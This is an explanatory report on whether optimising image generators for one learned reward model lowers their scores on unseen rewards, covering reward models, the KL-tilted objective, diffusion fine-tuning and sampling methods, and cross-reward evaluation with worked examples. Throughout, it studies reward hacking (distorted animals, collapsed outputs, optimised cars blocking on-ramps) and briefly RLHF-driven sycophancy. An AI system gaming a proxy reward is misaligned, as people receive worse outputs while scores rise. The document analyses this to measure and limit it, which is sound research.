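# Whether optimising a generative model for one learned reward lowers its score on unseen rewards, and what optimisation with few reward queries shows

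## What does it mean to optimise a generative model for a learned reward?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples of data such as images, video or protein structures. Text-to-image models, the most familiar kind, produce a picture from a short description called a prompt. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web. Many of these pictures are dull, and many captions fit their pictures only loosely, so by default the models' output has similar flaws. Users usually want a good-looking picture of what they asked for.

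A common way to make a generative model produce what users want is to score its outputs and optimise it for higher scores. The scores come from a reward model, a second network that researchers train on human ratings or choices and that can score any image. The base model is the generative model before this optimisation, and the target reward is the reward being optimised. Because the target only approximates human judgement, it matters whether optimising it also improves other rewards that approximate the same judgement but played no part in the optimisation, which is the question of cross-reward generalisation.

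### From noise to image

Most experiments on the question use diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes an image x_0 and mixes in random noise ε at a randomly chosen strength, giving x_t = a_t·x_0 + s_t·ε. The network learns to predict ε from this mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T, and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of the noise until a clean image remains. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 such steps. In Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of this research, the steps operate on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

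At any step, the sampler can also estimate the finished picture by subtracting all the predicted noise at once: x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t·ε̂)/a_t, where ε̂ is the network's prediction. These estimates are blurry early on and nearly right by the end. Reward models score clean images, so several of the methods below need this estimate to get a score before the image is finished. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ctrl-Z Sampling* that the early steps set the overall composition and later steps mostly sharpen detail, so a bad layout seldom gets repaired.

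A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network receives as an extra input at every step. This conditioning tends to be weak on its own, so samplers usually add classifier-free guidance. They run the network once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs. The sampler then uses (1+w)·ε̂(x_t, c) − w·ε̂(x_t, ∅), where w sets the strength of the guidance (Clark and colleagues use 7.5). For this to work, the developer has to sometimes train the network with an empty prompt.

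Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a related method, flow matching. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) describes the noisy image as a point on a straight line between a clean image and pure noise. The network predicts the direction of that line, and the sampler follows it back towards a clean image. Reward optimisation has the same objective and solution for both kinds of model.

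### The five scores

Five scores recur throughout this literature, and four of them are built on CLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a caption fits an image as 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It uses a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and adds no preference data, so strictly it is not a reward model, though researchers often use it as a reward.

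The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of a CLIP image encoder that rates pictures from 1 to 10. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictor's training data include AVA, a set of human ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, a similar set for generated images. The predictor takes no text input, so a picture gets the same score whatever the prompt was. This limitation becomes important when someone optimises a model for the score.

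PickScore is trained on real users' choices between images. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. They fine-tuned CLIP-H, a larger CLIP model, on 583,747 such choices so that it would score the chosen image higher than the rejected one for the same prompt.

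HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) starts from a CLIP model of the same size but is trained on different people's choices. Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors without special training in art and collected 798,090 choices between images for the same prompt. The prompts were photograph captions and user prompts from which ChatGPT had removed style words such as artists' names. The images came from several generators and from real photographs. *HPSv3* (2025), which describes a successor, argues that the real photographs are of low quality, so the data contain no very good photographs to mark the top of the scale.

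ImageReward is the only one of the five scores not built on CLIP. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from BLIP, another network for images and text, and trained it on 136,892 comparisons by recruited annotators across 8,878 prompts. The annotators judged how well each image matched the prompt, how faithful it looked and whether it was harmless, and then ranked the images. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(f(better) − f(worse)), where f is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning and negative scores are normal.

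| Score | Built on | Takes the prompt as input? | Usual range for generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L image encoder | No | about 5.5 to 8 |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | Yes | about 0.22 to 0.26 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-H | Yes | about 0.24 to 0.31 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Yes | about −1.2 to 1.2 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Yes | about 0.2 to 0.4 before the factor of 2.5 |

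Most of these ranges come from the plots in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) and need careful interpretation. Kirstain and colleagues define PickScore with a learned multiplier, which the plotted values seem to leave out, so other papers can report much larger scores for the same images. Small differences in score can also reflect large differences between models. In Clark and colleagues' comparison on the HPSv2 benchmark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695 and its much larger successor, SDXL, averages 0.2773. No off-the-shelf model in the comparison exceeds 0.279. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that the researchers fine-tuned on HPSv2 itself reaches 0.354, a gain many times larger than the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL.

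The scores predict human choices only moderately well. On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, PickScore agrees with the user 70.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for the aesthetic predictor. Random guessing also gets 56.8% under their scoring rule for ties, and human annotators who had not written the prompt got 68.0%. On Xu and colleagues' own test set, ImageReward scores highest, at 65.1%, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor. So each group's score does best on the data that group collected. Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt. In *DPOK* (2023), ImageReward agrees with human labels in 74% to 86% of comparisons on simple prompts about colour, number, location and composition, but in only 65% on complex prompts from real users.

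### The objective

If the average score were all that counted, the best policy would be to produce the highest-scoring image every time and nothing else. The usual objective therefore charges the model for moving away from where it started. Write p for the distribution of images that the optimised model produces and p_base for that of the base model. The aim is to choose p so as to

maximise E_p[r(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base).

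Here r(x) is the reward of image x and E_p is the average over images drawn from p. The KL divergence, KL(p‖p_base) = E_p[log p(x) − log p_base(x)], measures how far p has moved from p_base. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number α sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. If the model takes a text prompt, the same applies to each prompt separately.

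The problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define p_tilt(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/α)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = α·[log p_tilt(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z], and putting this into the objective leaves

E_p[r(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base) = α·log Z − α·KL(p‖p_tilt).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when p = p_tilt. The solution is therefore p_tilt, called the tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution reweighted in favour of high-scoring images.

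A smaller α means stronger optimisation. If the base model produces two images equally often, and one has an aesthetic score of 5.5 and the other 6.5, the optimised model produces the higher-scoring image e² ≈ 7 times as often as the other at α = 0.5, and e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often at α = 0.25. As α approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring images that the base model can produce. Images that the base model never produces stay at probability zero, however high their score.

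Drawing images from this solution is hard, even though we know its form. Kim and colleagues note that computing the unnormalised probability of even one image requires solving a differential equation that contains the diffusion model. In practice, people approximate the solution, and many methods drop the KL term, hoping that early stopping will keep the model close to the original.

### Four ways to pursue it

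Policy-gradient fine-tuning treats image generation as a chain of decisions. At each step, the state is the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward function scores only the finished image. Each step samples from a Gaussian distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute, so training can adjust the model's weights to make the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) and DPOK both work this way, and DPOK adds a KL penalty. Both methods use only the score that the reward function returns, but they need many scores. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, on a set of only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal.

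Group-based versions of this idea have become common for flow models. Xie and colleagues give Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as examples. These methods generate a group of images for one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so they don't need a separate network to estimate a typical image's score.

Backpropagation through the reward uses more information. A reward model is itself a neural network, so one can compute how its score would change with each pixel and then, running backwards through the sampler, with each weight of the generative model. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, does this, as does the closely related AlignProp. Going back through all 50 steps worked worse than going back through a few, because the gradients explode over long chains. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, differentiating through only the last step raised the reward most for a given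 amount of computation, and an improved variant of it raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops the sampler at a random late step and scores the finished image that the model predicts in one jump from there. They chose late steps because, over 40 steps of denoising, every image scored badly before step 15, and ImageReward's scores separated good images from poor ones only after about step 30.

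Both kinds of fine-tuning change the model's weights. When the KL term is included, the identity above shows that they minimise KL(p‖p_tilt) over the distributions the network can represent. Sampling-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes during image generation.

Gradient guidance is the more direct form of such intervention. At each step, the sampler scores its one-jump guess x̂_0 and computes a small change to the noisy image that would raise the score. It then adds this change, (1/α)·∇r(x̂_0), to the ordinary denoising direction. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution would require averaging exp(r/α) over every clean image that the noisy image could still become. Guidance uses the value at a single guess instead, and the error is largest early on, when the guess is blurriest and the composition is not yet settled. Methods of this type include DPS, FreeDoM and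 MPGD.

Search and resampling can work without gradients. The simplest version generates 16 images and keeps the one with the highest score. More elaborate versions compare candidates during sampling. In Ctrl-Z Sampling, Mao and colleagues let the sampler run normally as long as the score of its guess at the final image keeps rising. When the score stalls, the sampler adds some noise back, tries several new continuations and takes the best. If none beats the last accepted score, it returns to a noisier stage and tries again, up to a set depth. The search covers only the early steps, where a change can still alter the composition. Kim and colleagues' DAS also maintains several candidate images at once, and it combines resampling with gradient guidance. All these methods require extra denoising and scoring for every image they produce.

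### Overoptimisation

Kim and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model for the aesthetic score makes its images for the prompt "crocodile" drift far from anything the base model would draw, and their colours and backgrounds grow alike. In another of their experiments with the same target, a fine-tuned model distorted the features of the animals named in the prompts, but the aesthetic score still rose. The predictor never receives the prompt, so an attractive image of an animal that doesn't exist can score as well as one of a real crocodile.

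Overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the target reward so far that what it stands for gets worse. Clark and colleagues found that their methods improved the images at first and only later collapsed to near-copies of one high-scoring picture. A reward that scores one image at a time does not penalise this collapse, because each copy still scores highly. They tried randomly disabling units of the aesthetic predictor during training, hoping that a less predictable target would be harder to exploit, but the collapse occurred even with 95% of the units disabled. When they instead rewarded images for being hard to compress, which involves no learned preferences, too much optimisation filled the pictures with harsh, fine-grained texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

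An extra arm in an image is easy to spot, but a general decline in quality across thousands of images is harder to notice, and the target reward will not show it. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name two usual symptoms of overoptimisation: the images lose fidelity, and their scores fall on rewards not used in training.

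## How is performance on unseen rewards measured?

Zhang and colleagues used falling scores on other rewards to measure overoptimisation, and called the measure cross-reward generalisation. Until then, developers had mostly tried to limit overoptimisation by stopping training early or adding a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues argued that early stopping doesn't scale because someone has to inspect the pictures during training. They also noted that DPOK, the main study of KL penalties for diffusion models, had not measured overoptimisation.

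### A curve for each method

The procedure is simple. Researchers fine-tune a model on one reward and, at intervals during training, also score its images with a reward that plays no part in the training. The target reward goes on the horizontal axis and the unseen reward on the vertical axis. If p_s is the model after s updates, r the target and u the unseen reward, the curve runs through the points

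(E_{p_s}[r(x)], E_{p_s}[u(x)]).

Neither axis of the graph shows training time, so learning slowly does not make a method look worse. Zhang and colleagues measured speed separately by plotting the target reward against the number of reward queries.

They drew these curves for three pairs of rewards, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model. They trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated with ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, and trained on PickScore and evaluated with HPSv2. Each graph compares AlignProp, two versions of DDPO that differ in how often they update the model, and the group's own methods, TDPO and TDPO-R.

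Zhang and colleagues treat either a decline or a slow rise in the unseen score as a sign of overoptimisation. A decline is easy to recognise because the model scores worse than it did earlier in training. A slow rise is harder to interpret because the slope depends on the units of the two rewards. For example, the aesthetic score can rise by two points while HPSv2 moves by a few hundredths. A rise can therefore be called slow only in comparison with another method, using the same two rewards and prompts. The group called the measure a proxy for overoptimisation, so a low unseen score may have other causes.

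The choice of unseen reward affects which problems the curve can reveal. If a model trained for the aesthetic score produces images that don't match their prompts, ImageReward can detect this, but a second aesthetic predictor that also scored images without using the prompt would miss it.

### A point for each method

Kim and colleagues kept the two axes but plotted a single point for each method. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with either the aesthetic score or PickScore as the target. For each target they drew four graphs, two with an unseen reward (HPSv2 or ImageReward) on the vertical axis and two with a measure of diversity. They also drew the Pareto front of the earlier methods, a line through those that no other earlier method beats on both axes. A method above and to the right of this line has a combination of scores that no earlier method reached.

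This format puts fine-tuned models and sampling-time methods on the same graph. A training curve can't include sampling-time methods, because they have no training run and therefore no checkpoints. However, a single point doesn't show how a model's scores changed during training. If a model's unseen score rises and then falls back to where it started, its final point looks the same as that of a model whose unseen score never moved, even though an earlier checkpoint of the first model would have been better on the unseen reward.

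Researchers can still draw a curve for a sampling-time method by varying the strength of optimisation, either through α or through the number of candidate images. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues ran their method DAS and two alternatives with between 1 and 128 candidates. They plotted PickScore (the target reward) and HPSv2 (the unseen reward) against the amount of computation.

### Why compare at equal target reward?

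A method that barely changes the base model will barely change its scores on unseen rewards. It may therefore look safe compared with a method that has raised the target reward much further, and the invented numbers below show how this can mislead. Both methods start from the same base model, and training ends at an aesthetic score of 7.5 for method A and 6.5 for method B.

| Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward, method A | ImageReward, method B |
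|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (base model) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 (end of training) |
| 7.0 | 0.6 | not reached |
| 7.5 | 0.3 (end of training) | not reached |

At an aesthetic score of 6.5, A has an ImageReward of 0.8 and B has 0.6, so A, stopped early, is the better choice for images at that level. Comparing only the final models would favour B, which ends with an ImageReward of 0.6 against A's 0.3. The table allows no comparison above an aesthetic score of 6.5, because B never scores higher.

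If the unseen score is still rising with the target score, the bias can also favour the method that has raised the target score further, even if a slower method would have the same unseen score at the same target score. This makes Kim and colleagues' graphs against computation hard to interpret on their own. DAS has a higher HPSv2 score at a given amount of computation, but it also has a higher PickScore. To find out whether it gains more HPSv2 for each gain in PickScore, a reader has to compare HPSv2 at settings where the methods have equal PickScore.

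Zhang and colleagues' curves let readers compare methods at the same target score by drawing a vertical line at that score and seeing where each curve crosses it. They also matched scores for their sample pictures, which come from models with average aesthetic scores within 0.1 of 7 and use one fixed random seed. Without this matching, the pictures from the most heavily optimised model would probably look the strangest, whatever the method. Models with matching averages can still differ, since one may produce images that all score about 7 while another produces a mix of sixes and eights.

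### New rewards and new prompts

A study can test a fine-tuned model on unseen prompts, on unseen rewards, or on both. These tests detect different failures. A model can fail on a prompt it never saw in training even if the reward measures quality perfectly, and it can score poorly on an unseen reward even for the prompts it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues trained for the aesthetic score on the 45 animal names used with DDPO, then repeated the cross-reward evaluation on eight animals outside that list, including the snail, lobster and jellyfish. They did the same with four short descriptions from DPOK, such as "Four wolves in the park", which test colour, number, composition and location. A method could do well on four prompts by luck, but they are a useful addition because the names of single animals barely test whether a model follows a prompt's wording.

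*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of the same four kinds for a narrower test. Its method, SDPO, fine-tunes models that need only a few denoising steps, so the study scored images made in one, two, four and eight steps. After training on the aesthetic score, SDPO reached 8.163 on that score with eight steps, compared with 6.720 for DDPO and 5.745 for the base model. The study also reported ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but it used all four scores as training targets. The higher aesthetic score shows that the gain carries over to new prompts, but not whether it carries over to another reward.

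Kim and colleagues ran all their evaluations on prompts outside the training set but from the same source, using animal names for the aesthetic score and prompts from the HPSv2 dataset for PickScore. They measured both the target reward and ImageReward on these new prompts, which helps to show whether a low ImageReward comes from the change of prompts alone. If the target reward stays high while ImageReward is low, the model has carried over what it learned to the new prompts, and what it learned is the cause of the low ImageReward. Sampling-time methods have no training prompts, so for them this concern applies only to the prompts used to tune their settings.

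### Measures of diversity

Neither the target reward nor unseen rewards such as ImageReward and HPSv2 penalise a model for producing near-copies of one good picture. To detect such near-copies, Kim and colleagues used two measures that take a whole set of images as input.

Truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) measures how widely the images spread out once CLIP has turned each of them into a vector. The usual calculation treats the vectors as draws from a Gaussian distribution and takes the K largest eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_K of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along the K directions in which the images differ most. It then computes

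TCE = (K/2)·log(2πe) + ½·Σ_k log λ_k.

Truncating to K directions is necessary because CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, a small set of images has zero variance in most of them, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The other measure is the mean pairwise distance under LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by passing both through an image-recognition network and measuring how far apart the network's internal activations are, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. For n images x_1, …, x_n and LPIPS distance d, the measure is the average over all pairs:

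MPD = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).

CLIP learned from captions, so TCE responds mainly to differences that a caption might mention, such as subject, setting or style. LPIPS responds more to layout, colour and texture, so the two measures can disagree. Kim and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the same prompts, before any reward optimisation. SDXL's images were about as varied as Stable Diffusion 1.5's by TCE (46.1 against 46.0) but clearly less varied by mean LPIPS distance (0.568 against 0.662).

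Neither measure accounts for image quality. A model that filled its pictures with random artefacts could score well on both, so they are informative only alongside the rewards. The scores also depend on which images are compared. If images from 45 animal prompts are pooled, a model that has collapsed to one picture per animal still produces 45 different pictures. Comparing several images for the same prompt reveals that collapse much more clearly.

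### How an unseen reward stops being unseen

A reward is unseen only if nobody uses it to make decisions about the model. In the invented table, a researcher who stops method A when its ImageReward score peaks can report 0.8 instead of 0.3. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the researcher has now used ImageReward to choose it, so the 0.8 is weak evidence of how the model would score on a reward that played no part in the choice. The same problem arises when someone tries several values of α and keeps the one with the best ImageReward score.

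Random error also inflates the best score. If eight settings are equally good and each measured score has independent random error with standard deviation σ, the highest score will be about 1.4σ too high on average. With thousands of images per setting, σ is small, and the systematic effect of picking the peak probably matters more.

Researchers can keep checkpoint selection separate from evaluation, just as machine learning developers tune on one set of data and test on another. For example, they can use ImageReward to choose the checkpoint and report its HPSv2 score. Alternatively, they can fix a target level in advance and stop there regardless of the other scores. The first option works less well if the two rewards are closely related, as PickScore and HPSv2 are, because a checkpoint chosen for its score on one will tend to score well on the other.

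The published studies only partly separate these roles. TDPO-R uses a critic, a small auxiliary network that helps estimate rewards at intermediate denoising steps, and resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues compared this with resetting all the neurons, resetting only the dormant ones, and using a KL penalty instead. For this comparison, they trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated on ImageReward, the same pair as in their main results, so ImageReward scores had some influence on the choice of final method. The resulting bias is probably limited, since they compared only a handful of versions, repeated the comparison with HPSv2 and PickScore as the unseen rewards, and also tested the final method on two other targets. They took most of the remaining settings from DDPO's published code, which leaves less room for tuning, though they gave no reason for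 the ten-epoch interval. They also list only one random seed, so the curves don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

Kim and colleagues' appendix also reports that AlignProp collapsed towards the end of training, even with a KL penalty, and produced unrecognisable images, so they used checkpoints from before the collapse. This is more favourable to AlignProp than using the final model, but AlignProp's position on the graph then partly reflects their choice of checkpoint. An even earlier checkpoint would have had a lower target reward and perhaps better scores on unseen rewards.

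For DAS, they typically tried α at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, chose the best, and then searched more finely around it. They don't define "best". If they used ImageReward or HPSv2 to choose, those rewards were no longer strictly unseen. They also used ImageReward to compare tempering schedules, which control how quickly the reward's influence grows during sampling, but the schedules gave similar results. The fine-tuning baselines ran with settings close to those in their original papers, so DAS received more tuning for these tasks than its competitors did. This is a reason to discount small differences in its favour.

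A reward can also influence training without being maximised directly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty only to the images whose target reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. It ranks the batch by the target reward, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, then penalises the images that rank much higher on the target reward than on the other two. This discourages the same disagreement between rewards that a cross-reward test is meant to detect, so a fair test of a model trained this way needs a reward other than these two.

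## When should raising one reward raise or lower another?

A cross-reward curve can rise throughout, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. If the model samples exactly from the tilted distribution, a single covariance determines which of these happens. Real training only approximates that distribution, so this result describes the effect of the objective and leaves out any failure of the optimiser.

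### The covariance identity

Write r1 for the target reward, r2 for the unseen reward and b for 1/α, so that b = 0 is the base model and a larger b means stronger optimisation. The tilted distribution is then p_b(x) = p_base(x)·exp(b·r1(x))/Z(b), where Z(b) is the base model's average of exp(b·r1). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d/db log p_b(x) = r1(x) − E_b[r1],

because the derivative of log Z(b) is the mean of r1 under p_b. As b grows, an image becomes more likely if its target reward is above the current average and less likely if it is below. Multiplying by r2 and averaging over the current images gives

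d/db E_b[r2] = E_b[r2·(r1 − E_b[r1])] = Cov_b(r1, r2).

Optimising one reward raises an unseen reward while the two covary positively among the images the model currently produces, and the unseen reward starts to fall when that covariance turns negative.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a standard property of exponential tilting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves it for any bounded r2. In that paper, r2 measures how strongly a language model agrees with a user's false belief, and the identity gives the condition under which optimising a learned reward makes the model agree more.

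Replacing r2 with r1 gives Var_b(r1), which is never negative, so the target reward never falls. Dividing the derivative for r2 by the derivative for r1 gives the slope of the cross-reward curve, Cov_b(r1, r2)/Var_b(r1). This is also the slope of the least-squares line that predicts r2 from r1 among the model's current images.

The tilt multiplies the probability of all images with the same target reward by the same factor. It therefore changes how often each level of r1 occurs but not the mix of images at that level. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves this as a lemma. Let m(t) be the average r2 of the base model's images with r1 = t. Then E_b[r2] = E_b[m(r1)]. If m never falls as t rises, strengthening the tilt can't lower E_b[r2], because two nondecreasing functions of the same quantity never have negative covariance. The average unseen reward can fall only if, over some range of target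 scores, images with higher r1 have lower r2 on average. The slope formula, this condition on m and the numerical examples below are this report's own derivations from the identity.

The tilt applies to each prompt separately, so the overall change in r2 is the average of the covariances within prompts. A correlation computed over images pooled from many prompts can therefore be misleading. Some prompts produce images that score well on both rewards and others produce images that score badly on both, which makes the pooled correlation positive. But the optimiser can't replace a hard prompt with an easy one, so this part of the correlation doesn't raise r2.

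### Gaussian rewards

Suppose that the two rewards are jointly Gaussian across the base model's images, with standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ. Multiplying a Gaussian distribution by exp(b·r1) shifts its means but leaves its variances and covariance unchanged, so Cov_b(r1, r2) equals ρσ1σ2 at every b. Integrating the identity, r1 gains b·σ1² and r2 gains b·ρσ1σ2. The KL divergence from the base model is b²σ1²/2, so b·σ1 = √(2·KL) and

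gain in r1 = σ1·√(2·KL)
gain in r2 = ρ·σ2·√(2·KL).

If σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 1, ρ = 0.3 and the KL divergence is 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms), then √(2 × KL) is 2, so r1 gains 1.0 and r2 gains 0.6. The cross-reward curve is a straight line, so if ρ is positive, r2 keeps rising with r1 however strong the optimisation.

This depends on the Gaussian shape holding far out in the tail. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the optimised model's average image scores two standard deviations above the base model's average on r1. About one base image in 44 scores that high, so a few thousand base images would be enough to check how r1 and r2 relate there. At α = 0.1, the weakest setting that Kim and colleagues typically tried for DAS, the same σ1 gives a shift of five standard deviations. Only about one base image in 3.5 million scores that high, and probably nobody has checked the relation among such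 images.

### A case that turns

Suppose the base model produces three kinds of image. Ordinary images have probability 0.70, with r1 = 5 and r2 = 0. Polished images have probability 0.29, with r1 = 6 and r2 = 1, so they score higher than ordinary images on both rewards. Glitched images have probability 0.01, with r1 = 8 and r2 = −1.5, so their target reward, r1, is far too high.

Each kind's weight is its base probability times exp(b·r1). Subtracting 5 from every r1 changes nothing after normalisation and keeps the numbers small. At b = 1 the weights are then 0.70·e⁰ = 0.700, 0.29·e¹ = 0.788 and 0.01·e³ = 0.201, which sum to 1.689. Mean r2 is (0.788·1 − 0.201·1.5)/1.689 = 0.288. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

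| b | Ordinary | Polished | Glitched | Mean r1 | Mean r2 | Cov_b(r1, r2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 5.32 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 39.1% | 3.7% | 5.50 | 0.336 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 11.9% | 5.82 | 0.288 | −0.306 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 31.2% | 58.7% | 7.07 | −0.568 | −1.151 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces ordinary images with polished ones, and r2 rises. It peaks at 0.340 when b is about 0.62, is back at the base model's level by b = 1.04, and keeps falling after that, while r1 climbs throughout. Glitched images cause the fall in r2. They are rare, but each unit of b multiplies their weight relative to ordinary images by e³ ≈ 20, compared with e ≈ 2.7 for polished ones.

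This is hard to foresee from the base model's images. Across them, r1 and r2 have a correlation of 0.61, twice that in the Gaussian example, where r2 never reverses direction. A sample of 100 images from the base model would contain no glitched image 37% of the time, and the measured correlation would then be 1. So correlation measured on ordinary outputs does not predict how well gains transfer under strong optimisation.

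The example also shows that a better sampler does not prevent overoptimisation. At α = 0.5, the tilted distribution maximises the objective, yet a perfect sampler of it returns a glitched image 59% of the time. If r2 tracks what people want from the target reward, even perfect sampling overoptimises when α is too small, and a flawed sampler that missed the glitched images would do better.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. This makes scoring errors more likely among rare images, which is a reason to expect the high-scoring ones to be bad. An unreliable score can also be too low, but optimisation will not favour those images.

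The Pareto front of images, rather than methods, also helps explain the turn in r2. In the example, polished images beat ordinary ones on both rewards, but neither polished nor glitched images beat the other on both. r2 first rises because the model produces fewer ordinary images, then falls because glitched images replace polished ones. Among images on the front, a higher r1 always comes with a lower r2, so if a model produced only these images, the two rewards would have a negative covariance unless all the images scored the same.

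Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, make the same point about image models, that rewards can improve together while images are poor but conflict once images are close to the Pareto front. They trained a text-to-image model on a CLIP text-alignment score alone. At step 200, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and two scores of human preference had barely changed. By step 400, the CLIP score was up 7.3% and ICT, another alignment score, was up 6.2%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Two unseen rewards can therefore move in opposite directions in the same run. This doesn't show that the model had reached the Pareto front, since training can also lower the preference scores when a higher CLIP score doesn't require it.

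### The shape of the curve under best-of-N

A similar identity holds for best-of-N, which keeps the output with the highest r1 score out of N. Shapira and colleagues show that, without ties for first place, best-of-N changes mean r2 by N·Cov_base(r2, U^(N−1)), where U is an output's quantile, the share of base outputs that score no higher on r1. This change depends only on how outputs rank on r1, whereas in the tilted distribution the size of the differences between their scores also matters.

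This makes a large difference in the three-kind example. Best-of-N returns a glitched image whenever at least one of the N candidates is glitched, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. Its mean r2 peaks at N = 8, where it is 0.75 and mean r1 is 6.10. The tilted distribution with the same mean r1 has a mean r2 of only 0.16. Its KL divergence is smaller, 0.61 nats compared with 0.96, as it must be by construction. But raising r1 with the least KL divergence here means producing more glitched images, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a good r2. Best-of-N also returns more glitched images as N grows, and at N = 64 its mean r2 is −0.19.

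In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim a theorem about methods in which stronger optimisation always shifts probability from lower to higher target scores, including best-of-N and exact tilting. Under these methods, the mean of any bounded, non-negative true reward would either move in one direction or turn exactly once as optimisation gets stronger. It could therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily.

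All four shapes can occur, but the claim that the curve turns at most once looks too strong. If the example also includes a fourth kind of image, with a base probability of one in a million, r1 = 10 and r2 = 2, mean r2 still rises to about 0.34 and falls to −0.56 at b = 2. It then rises again to 1.80 at b = 6, so the curve turns twice. Adding 1.5 to every r2 makes the reward non-negative, as the theorem requires, without changing the curve's shape. The proof seems to fail because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of optimisation. A search for the best stopping point can settle on the wrong one if it assumes a single peak.

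### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. This is a stricter test than a downturn. In the three-kind example, with r2 as the true reward, the downturn begins at b = 0.62, but hacking by this definition begins only at b = 1.04.

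The definition was tested in five settings, including a traffic simulator with some self-driving cars. In the simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was low total commuting time, and the two were correlated under ordinary driving. Optimising speed taught the self-driving cars to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. Total commuting time rose to about 25 times its level under the base policy. In all five settings, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated at the start, but the true reward ended below the base policy's.

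Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward. For a generator that makes one output per prompt, it says that

(gain in r2)/σ2 ≥ (1/ρ)·[(gain in r1)/σ1 − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where ρ, σ1 and σ2 are the correlation and standard deviations under the base model. Here χ² = E_base[(p/p_base − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL does. The theorem requires ρ > 0 and a new distribution p that produces nothing the base model never produces. To see why it holds, split the standardised r1 into ρ times the standardised r2 plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with r2. Moving from p_base to p can shift the average of a quantity with unit variance by at most √χ², so the remainder can account for only that much of the gain in r1, times √(1 − ρ²).

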